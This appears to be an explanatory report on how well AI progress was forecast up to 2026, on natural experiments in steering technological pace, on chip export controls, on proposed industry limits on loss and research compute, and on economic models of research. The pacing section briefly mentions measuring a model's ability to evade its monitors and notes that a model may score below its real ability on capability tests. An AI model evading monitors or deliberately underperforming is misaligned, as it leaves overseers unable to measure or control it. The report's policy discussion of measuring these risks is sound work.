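The panel also underestimated AI in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so this forecast alone would not prove that the experts were badly calibrated, but together with their errors on benchmarks, it suggests that they were.

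A different group came closer. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast scores for the end of 2025. The table shows results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
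| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

The respondents were an unusual group, most of whom had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts, and half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among those who had answered before the news. Later respondents gave higher forecasts, and the final median was almost exactly right. Its accuracy is therefore better evidence of how well people update than of how well they anticipate a jump.

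### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers who had been accused of believing AI companies' hype, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. His forecast of the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was better. He expected six hours, while most of the panel expected three, which models had reached by April 2026.

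Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026, she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the faster recent trend was real. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR published the same month would have given about 65 hours. After one new model in February, Cotra decided that 24 hours was much too low and raised her estimate to more than 100. METR's tests may never show whether 24 hours was too low.

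Todd finds that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too fast, and then only slightly. What they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months. Some bold forecasts were right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called "pure fantasy". The progress came, and Schmidt was one of the few people who had foreseen it.

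### Kokotajlo and AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined OpenAI and then left to lead the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It is a year-by-year story of AI's development. Nardo (2026) checks its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, which was roughly right.

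Kokotajlo's political and cultural forecasts did worse than his technical ones. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological versions, and AI that changed people's political views. Propaganda grew less than he had feared, and he has said that he was probably wrong about persuasion. He could extend trends in compute and capability to make the technical forecasts, but he had no comparable trend for how voters or governments would respond.

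In 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. When they scored it themselves in August 2026, they found that the world had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the world falls one to three months behind the scenario every ten months. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was meant to show the single most likely path, and the group's median dates were later.

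Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which matches 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions.

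They then moved their forecasts earlier. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system its company would rather keep than all its human researchers, would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, every member of the team expected such a system in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Simple extrapolations of several measures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

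The conclusion that the model failed is only as certain as METR's estimate. With a total speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives AI a contribution of only 1.23. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, and they did not reach a firm conclusion about why their model was wrong. If a forecast moves by a year or more mainly because of one report, its original range was probably too narrow.

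### Revenue, politics and everyday work

The 421 people in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

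Superforecasters in LEAP later forecast revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, forecasting $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

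Respondents to the same survey overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

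Customers are paying for AI, but large effects inside most businesses have been slower to appear. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In early 2025 Todd predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and he thinks he was right.

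### When AI would match the best forecasters

The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute tests AI and top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events. It grades them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

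In 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and the best language model scored 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in a little over a year. The Forecasting Research Institute projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed, slightly earlier than the central projection.

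Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the human scores on ForecastBench are out of date. It also notes that professionals had beaten AI by a large margin in every quarterly Metaculus contest until then, with both sides answering the same new questions. Good Judgment accepts that those questions are all short-term, which limits the conclusions. If the institute is right about parity, the straight line was much closer than Silver's forecast, and Cowen was about right.

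### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older rate, so he often forecast something in between. Cotra made a similar compromise, but closer to the older trend. The compromise was reasonable because longer histories made forecasts of technology costs more accurate in Farmer and Lafond's back-test. A forecaster who distrusts a recent acceleration will therefore often be right, although this acceleration lasted.

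The other reason is that benchmark scores near zero tend to rise along an S-curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow by a steady factor. Suppose a score starts at 2% and the odds double every four months. The score will be about 4% after four months and 57% after two years, but someone who adds two percentage points every four months will forecast 14% after two years. Todd made this mistake with early results, and it may also explain why so many people thought low scores on hard benchmarks meant that success was far away.

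Updating often does not remove the bias if each update is too small. Stephanie Chan, one of the 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Unbiased forecasts would err in both directions.

But forecasters can overcorrect. If the 12-hour horizon measured in February doubled every 3.6 months, following Cotra's trend, it would reach about 80 hours ten months later. Her revised forecast of more than 100 hours requires even faster progress. If the speed-up of 2024 to 2026 came from a change in training that is now complete, as nostalgebraist suspects, forecasts that assume further acceleration could be too high.

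### Which forecasts people choose to score

Todd published his review in October 2026, two months before many of the forecasts were due. Underestimates are easier to detect early than overestimates. If one person forecasts a score of 30% for December and another forecasts 99%, a result of 94% in September already proves the first wrong, but the second cannot be proved wrong until December. The same problem affects the researchers' forecast of 2054 for mathematics, which became a famous error as soon as AI solved a problem early. A forecast that AI will master some other skill by 2035 cannot be shown to be too optimistic until that year.

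Many people wrote stories about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is well known largely because so much of it came true. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well such stories predict in general. The story is at least precise enough to check easily. Nardo notes that his later work covers a much wider range of dates and outcomes, which makes it harder to prove wrong.

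It is also too early to score most forecasts of the largest changes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method. But the people behind these methods follow the same news and read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently.

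Forecasters' short-term accuracy is not yet a guide to whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the XPT, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

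## Evidence on steering the pace: demand, research spending and restrictions

When a trend's inputs have grown steadily, its record shows little about what would happen if someone changed them. Governments have occasionally changed such inputs abruptly by ordering huge numbers of weapons, multiplying research budgets or banning chip exports. Economists call these episodes natural experiments because they roughly resemble experiments that researchers would have liked to run.

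### Wartime demand

Ordinary cost data rarely show how much production lowers costs, because cumulative production grows steadily over time and lower prices raise sales. Data on American arms production in the Second World War largely avoid both problems. The armed forces ordered aircraft, ships and guns because they needed them for the war, regardless of price changes, and output rose and fell too abruptly to follow a smooth exponential.

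*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used this period to separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time. Suppose, as an invented example, that in one year cumulative production of a bomber quadruples and its cost falls by 42%, while cumulative production of a truck doubles and its cost falls by 28%. If experience and time affect both products equally, the bomber's extra doubling explains why its cost fell to 58% of its old level and the truck's only to 72%. Dividing 58 by 72 gives about 0.8, so each doubling cuts cost by about 20%. The truck's one doubling would therefore bring its cost down to about 80% of the old level, and the further fall to 72%, a decline of about 10% a year, came with the passage of time.

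In the real data, experience and time each explained about half of the fall in costs, so neither Wright's law nor Moore's law was right on its own.

The effect of a subsidy on cost depends on how much of the decline comes from increased production and how much would have happened anyway. Take an industry in which cost has fallen by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If half of that decline (measured in logarithms) would have happened anyway, an extra doubling would cut the cost of a $100 product to about $89, rather than the $80 predicted by the plain experience curve. On the same assumptions, a collapse in orders would roughly halve the rate of decline but not stop it.

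It is uncertain how far the split applies to other industries. The war lasted only a few years, and many of the weapons were new, so factories were still making the easy improvements. The part of the fall in costs that came with time also includes what manufacturers could learn from one another's products and from military research, and a country that stopped producing altogether might lose some of that too. The study is still better evidence that buying more of something makes it cheaper than a peacetime experience curve is.

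### The research behind Moore's law

Chips improved at a nearly constant rate for decades, but the research effort behind them did not stay constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

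Doubling every two years is a continuously compounded growth rate of 35% a year. If that rate stays the same while effort rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes one-eighteenth as much growth as before.

Nobody has a direct count of the researchers. The working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), describes how the team estimated their number:

1. Add up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world.
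2. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, use patents to estimate how much of the spending went on semiconductors.
3. Divide the total by the average income of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

The last step also allows for the possibility that companies hire less able people as they expand, because those people count for less if they are paid less.

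Between 1971 and 2014, this measure of effort rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by 6.8% a year and halved about every ten years. Other ways of counting the spending give increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold. The lowest figure accounts for companies' diversification by counting only a fraction of each company's research, equal to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Intel's research effort rose 347-fold, mostly because the company was so small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research.

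Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. If the flow grows only with the three-quarters power of their number, an 18-fold rise in researchers has the effect of a ninefold rise. Productivity has then fallen ninefold rather than 18-fold, which is still a large decline. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines outside chips, in research on crops, cancer and heart disease.

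The figures suggest what would happen if effort stopped growing. Suppose that ideas get harder to find because of the progress already made, and that the past relation continues. After t years of constant effort

growth rate = 35% / (1 + 0.068 × t)

The table compares the results with the old trend.

| Years from now | Density if effort keeps growing | Density if effort stays constant | Doubling time with constant effort |
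|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 32 | 14 | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 1,024 | 80 | 4.7 years |

Progress would slow within a few years but would not stop. Extra spending also acts gradually. If the industry permanently doubled its research effort and then let it grow at the old rate, density would be about six years ahead of the original trend after a decade. The lead would never exceed about ten years, because the industry would reach the harder problems sooner. On these assumptions, a single increase in spending moves the trend forward by some years, but making the trend permanently steeper would require effort to grow faster every year.

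The 18-fold rise does not prove that research caused the progress, because better chips also brought in revenue that paid for more research. The calculation also assumes that density grew at a constant rate. If growth slowed, research productivity fell even further than calculated. To test for cause and effect, economists have studied research funding that arrived for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology.

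### War research and the space race

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 research contracts with companies and universities, including work on radar and the mass production of penicillin. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) tracked the counties and fields of technology that received the contracts. By about 1970, the most heavily funded local clusters were producing about 50% more patents than comparable ones, although the OSRD had closed soon after the war. High-tech employment and the number of new companies also grew.

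The OSRD chose contractors who were already good at the work, so their areas might have pulled ahead anyway. Gross and Sampat therefore checked whether these areas had been growing faster before the war. Some of the local gains may also have come at the expense of other places, as inventors moved to the new clusters. But American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the OSRD had funded, and relocation within the country would not alone explain that shift. Public money seems to have changed the direction of research for decades.

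In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied NASA's spending during the space race with the Soviet Union, which reached over 4% of the federal budget in 1966. They used declassified American intelligence reports to identify the technologies in which the Soviets were strong, then looked at places whose earlier patents were in those technologies. These places received more money when the race began, for reasons that had little to do with their own economic prospects. In these places, manufacturing output, employment and investment rose in space-related industries. The gains were about as large as those from other kinds of government spending, so the programme's focus on research brought no obvious extra benefit.

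One possible reason for the difference is that radar and electronics had more civilian uses than moon rockets. The two studies also measure different outcomes, and a programme can greatly increase patenting in its field while having an ordinary effect on factory output. Neither study measures the slope of a technical trend, such as cost per transistor. They are good evidence that governments can redirect research, but weaker evidence on how far governments can speed it up.

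### Export controls on AI chips

Cutting off an input is another way to test its importance. In October 2022, the United States banned the sale to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. It also restricted machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its leading H100 but exchanged data slowly enough to be legal. A year later the government dropped the data-exchange threshold, which banned the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had roughly a seventh of the H100's speed. In 2025 the government blocked the H20, allowed it again, and in December announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200. Chinese companies therefore faced changing restrictions with gaps between them.

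DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its December 2024 model, V3, on about 2,000 H800 chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of what the American company Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower ability. Some of DeepSeek's savings came from working around the H800's slow connections. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money.

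Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, the numbers set during training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models trail the best closed ones. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counted the days between the two releases.

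| Open-weight model | Country | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | United States | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The lag had grown since the model's release because it increases by a day every day until the next open model appears. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

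Other measures also show a lag of a few months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind on METR's time horizon. On a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of several leading American models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

Mozilla also finds that the time horizon of open models has been doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would match closed ones in about 11 months. This extrapolation is fragile because a follower can often catch up quickly by copying, then slow down once there is less to copy. Mozilla develops open-source software, so it has a stake in the subject.

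It is tempting to conclude that the controls failed. But a short lag is what one should expect even from a large cut in compute. Recall that algorithms and extra compute together have improved AI as much as a 27-fold yearly increase in compute would have done with fixed methods. If two companies improve at that rate and one always has more compute, then

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(27)

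If two companies have equally good methods, one with a third of the other's compute will be four months behind, and one with a tenth will be about eight months behind. So a lag of three or four months is consistent with a threefold shortage of compute. If a shortage of compute also slows the search for better methods, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, the lag should be longer.

It is also unclear how much compute Chinese companies lacked. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The best guess is almost 70 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Companies could also stockpile chips before each new rule and rent chips in other countries. If many of the chips got through, the lag is better evidence of weak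 enforcement than of how much progress depends on compute.

Chinese companies could also learn from American ones. They read the same research papers, and in early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Such copying lets a company with far less compute stay close to the leader, but doesn't give it an easy way to get ahead. The Chinese state has also been funding the country's own chip industry, which makes it still harder to isolate the effect of the controls.

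The American models in the table show that access to chips is only part of the explanation. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind at release, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Five models are too few for a statistical comparison, but the team's skill and the company's willingness to release its best model matter too.

The shortage may affect how many people can use Chinese models more than how good the models are. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot could let other organisations run the model on their own chips by releasing the weights.

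Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them. If those models would have matched the American frontier, the controls delayed China by a few months. If they would have been three months behind anyway, the controls achieved little by this measure. The available data are not enough to tell which is true.

### Limits on loss

In 2026, several AI developers proposed slowing their own progress, rather than a rival's as export controls do. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November, he proposed common limits on pretraining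 loss, which could serve as a measure for those standards.

A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model within a limit on compute, but a limit on loss would still restrict how strong that model could be. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought this made loss a much better measure than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Loss is also available as soon as pretraining ends, and Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be at that point.

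Kaplan's main objection is that capability can rise a great deal while loss stays the same, as it did from GPT-4o to o3. The gain was 22 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's models before late 2025. A rule setting the minimum allowed loss just below GPT-4o's would have allowed o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, which was less capable than o3 despite its lower loss.

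Limits on training compute have a related weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability from the same compute. A threshold designed for pretraining can therefore miss a model that gained most of its ability from a relatively small amount of reasoning training.

Companies could also make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan argues that changes to the training method could do this with almost no downside. For example, a company could move some computer code out of pretraining and into a later stage. The model would do badly on a loss test that consists of code, and an auditor who saw only the loss would not notice that it learned the missing material afterward.

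A limit on pretraining might make AI more dangerous, because it would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. According to 凤凰网科技, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

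Companies could also use the waiting time to look for better training methods, an objection Lorica takes from Anthropic's reply. They could then apply them all at once when the limit was lifted. Something similar may already have happened by accident at OpenAI, where loss fell steeply in 2026, possibly because two years of improvements arrived together. A limit on loss could therefore turn a steady decline into a plateau followed by a drop, without changing the average pace much.

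These objections count most against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measures. Kaplan wants companies to publish their losses too, but to combine them with three other measurements, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists:

- the capability of the finished model, on a scale such as the ECI
- the model's ability to evade the systems that monitor it
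- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan also links the measurements to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Such a delay would directly slow the feedback from AI to AI research, whatever method produced the model. A broader set of measures is harder to evade but also harder to agree on. Capability tests also have a weakness, because a model may score below its actual ability.

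### Limits on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose restricting AI capabilities research itself. A company would log everything its chips do, classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the published shares. In their example, a company that uses 66% of its compute to improve AI capabilities would reduce that to 20% and use most of the rest to serve customers.

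This would cover reinforcement learning and experiments with new algorithms as well as pretraining, so it addresses the shifts that Kaplan expects under a limit on loss. It assumes that researchers need compute to make progress. The scaling experiments give this some support, since certain methods seem to help only in large runs. But an idea that needs little compute and works at every scale would not be held back by the limit.

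A fixed share also becomes less strict as a company buys more chips. Lowering the share from 66% to 20% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute tripled every year, capabilities compute would return to its old level after about 13 months. To hold research at a constant level, the permitted share would have to keep falling.

The effect of restricting capabilities research depends on how companies classify their work. A team training a model to write better code for customers could call this product development, even though the same skill speeds up AI research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work through. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research,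 but that would also restrict safety research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic system could not withstand determined cheating. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% of compute.

No group of companies has yet tried any of these limits together, so there are no results to examine. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, but one company's delay shows little about the pace of the industry.

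Getting enough companies to take part may be harder than choosing a measure. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman presenting three proposals that the industry has discussed to OpenAI's employees, and predicts that agreement among all the leading developers will be difficult. The best open-weight model, from Moonshot, is about three months behind the leading American models. If the American companies paused for longer than that and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would overtake them. But if Moonshot's pace depends on learning from American models, it would slow down too, and the American companies could pause for longer without being overtaken. The lag is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine how long a pause would be safe.

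## Economic models of central planning and decentralised research

Governments can redirect research with money, as the United States did during the Second World War, but someone still has to choose the technical approaches. Economists have used models to compare central planning with decentralised research, because nobody can observe the same decade under both. Each model's assumptions may hold in some fields but not others.

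### Hayek on local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planning an economy is not just a matter of calculation, because nobody can know every resource, every method and everyone's wants. Much of this knowledge consists of details of time and place, such as a machine that is idle this week, a worker with an unusual skill or a ship that sails half empty. Statistics combine these details, so central planners never see them. Prices let people who know the details coordinate without a planner. If a source of tin disappears, for example, the price of tin rises, and its users economise without needing to know why.

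Hayek's argument against central planning is weaker for research than for ordinary production. He conceded that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. An untested idea also has no market price, so a laboratory cannot use prices to decide which idea to try. But researchers do have plenty of local knowledge, such as which experiment almost worked and which instrument gives unreliable readings.

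Hayek also pointed out that a detailed plan would be much easier to draw up if circumstances seldom changed. Detailed planning is therefore poorly suited to a field in which the best method changes every few months.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) argues that published results coordinate scientists as prices coordinate buyers and sellers. It compares science to a group assembling a large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a separate share of the pieces, few pieces in any share fit together. If each gets a complete copy of the puzzle, the group does little better than its best member. The helpers work fastest on one puzzle in sight of one another, because each piece someone fits shows the others what to try next. If a supervisor directed every move, the group would work no faster than one person.

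Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." On a radio programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked about technical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. The story shows how hard it is to foresee the uses of pure science, though the bomb itself came from a government programme with a definite goal.

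The jigsaw comparison assumes that everyone can see everyone else's progress. University scientists publish their results, but companies often keep theirs secret, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's report. Rivals that keep secrets are more like helpers who each work on a separate copy of the puzzle. Polanyi deliberately set aside industrial and government laboratories, where much of the work on chips and AI takes place.

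Science as Polanyi described it still has authority, because scientists judge one another's papers and job applications by shared standards. Polanyi accepted that these standards sometimes suppress original work. If a hundred independent laboratories share a mistaken belief, they may all reject the same good idea.

### Parallel research

If an approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working, and five teams try five independent approaches, the chance that at least one works is

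1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If all five teams copy one approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20%, because they succeed or fail together. Real cases usually fall between this and full independence. Suppose that five designs all need a new material, which has a 50% chance of becoming available, and that each design would then have a 40% chance of working. Each has a 20% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is only 46%.

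Richard Nelson, an economist at the research organisation RAND, showed in 1961 that parallel projects can even save money. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes his example, in which the US Air Force wants a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it finds one, and otherwise a poor one.

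| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because having a second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Scherer added the option of building prototypes one after another, which Nelson had left out. This option costs the least but takes the longest, so the best plan depends on the cost of delay. Scherer also found that building in sequence becomes more attractive when lessons from early trials help later ones.

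These calculations support diversity, which is different from decentralisation. The Air Force in the example is a single planner that can pay for three designs, and the American government at first backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. Independent teams do not always choose different approaches. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that many possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge. Rivals who see the same options may all pick the one that looks best.

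### One approval or two

An inventor turned down by one company can try another, but one turned down by a ministry may have no alternative. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two such arrangements, a "polyarchy", in which either of two reviewers can approve a project, and a "hierarchy", in which both must approve it.

Suppose that two reviewers each pass 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If one approval is enough, a good project fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 91% of good projects pass (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), as do 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If both must approve, 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones pass. The table shows the results for 100 projects of each kind.

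| | Either may approve | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects approved | 91 | 49 |
| Bad projects approved | 51 | 9 |
| Net gain if a success gains 3 and a failure costs 1 | 222 | 138 |
| Net gain if a success gains 1 and a failure costs 3 | −62 | 22 |

The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which here happens with 42 good projects and 42 bad ones. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether a project with mixed reviews is worth trying. If a success gains 3 and a failure loses 1, such a project is worth trying when more than a quarter of all projects are good. Much research resembles this case, since a failed experiment usually costs only its budget, while a success can be useful for decades. A project that could cause a serious accident is closer to the opposite case, where a failure loses more than a success gains.

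If the reviewers always agree, both rules pass 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, so a second opinion adds nothing. A ministry can also create a polyarchy by giving two of its offices separate budgets.

The table assumes that reviewers keep the same standards under both rules. Sah and Stiglitz argue that they would not, because a company has reason to be stricter when it may be looking at a rival's rejects and nobody will check its decision. This can change which rule is better. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects weakens the case for polyarchy. But in an example where reviewers adjust their standards and successes and failures count equally, polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good.

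### Too little research or too much

A company pays the full cost of its research, but others can often use the results without paying. This discourages investment in basic research most, because its uses are hard to predict and even harder to own. According to the HET Website, a reference on the history of economic thought, Nelson argued in 1959 that companies invest less in research than would be best for society. He later called this "market failure" approach a "disastrous way to think about the role of the state". The 1959 argument supports public funding more directly than it supports central planning.

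Competition for a valuable invention can have the opposite effect. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but that competing companies may carry it too far. Suppose each company tries one approach, which costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success, and a $100 million prize goes to one of the successful companies at random. The fourth approach adds $10.2 million to the total expected prize and the fifth adds only $8.2 million, so a planner would stop at four. But companies will keep joining as long as an equal share of the expected prize is more than $10 million, so eight will join. The expected net gain is $19 million with four companies but only $3 million with eight, because much of what the later entrants expect to win comes from their rivals.

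If the winner could keep only half of the invention's value, the first company would just break even and a second would stay out. The same model can therefore produce too many companies or too few, depending on how much of the value the winner keeps.

### Racing to quick wins

Competition also affects which projects companies choose. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives an example in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6 if neither exists yet. Once companies have one, the other adds only half its original value. Getting the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13, while getting the treatment first yields 6 + 5 = 11.

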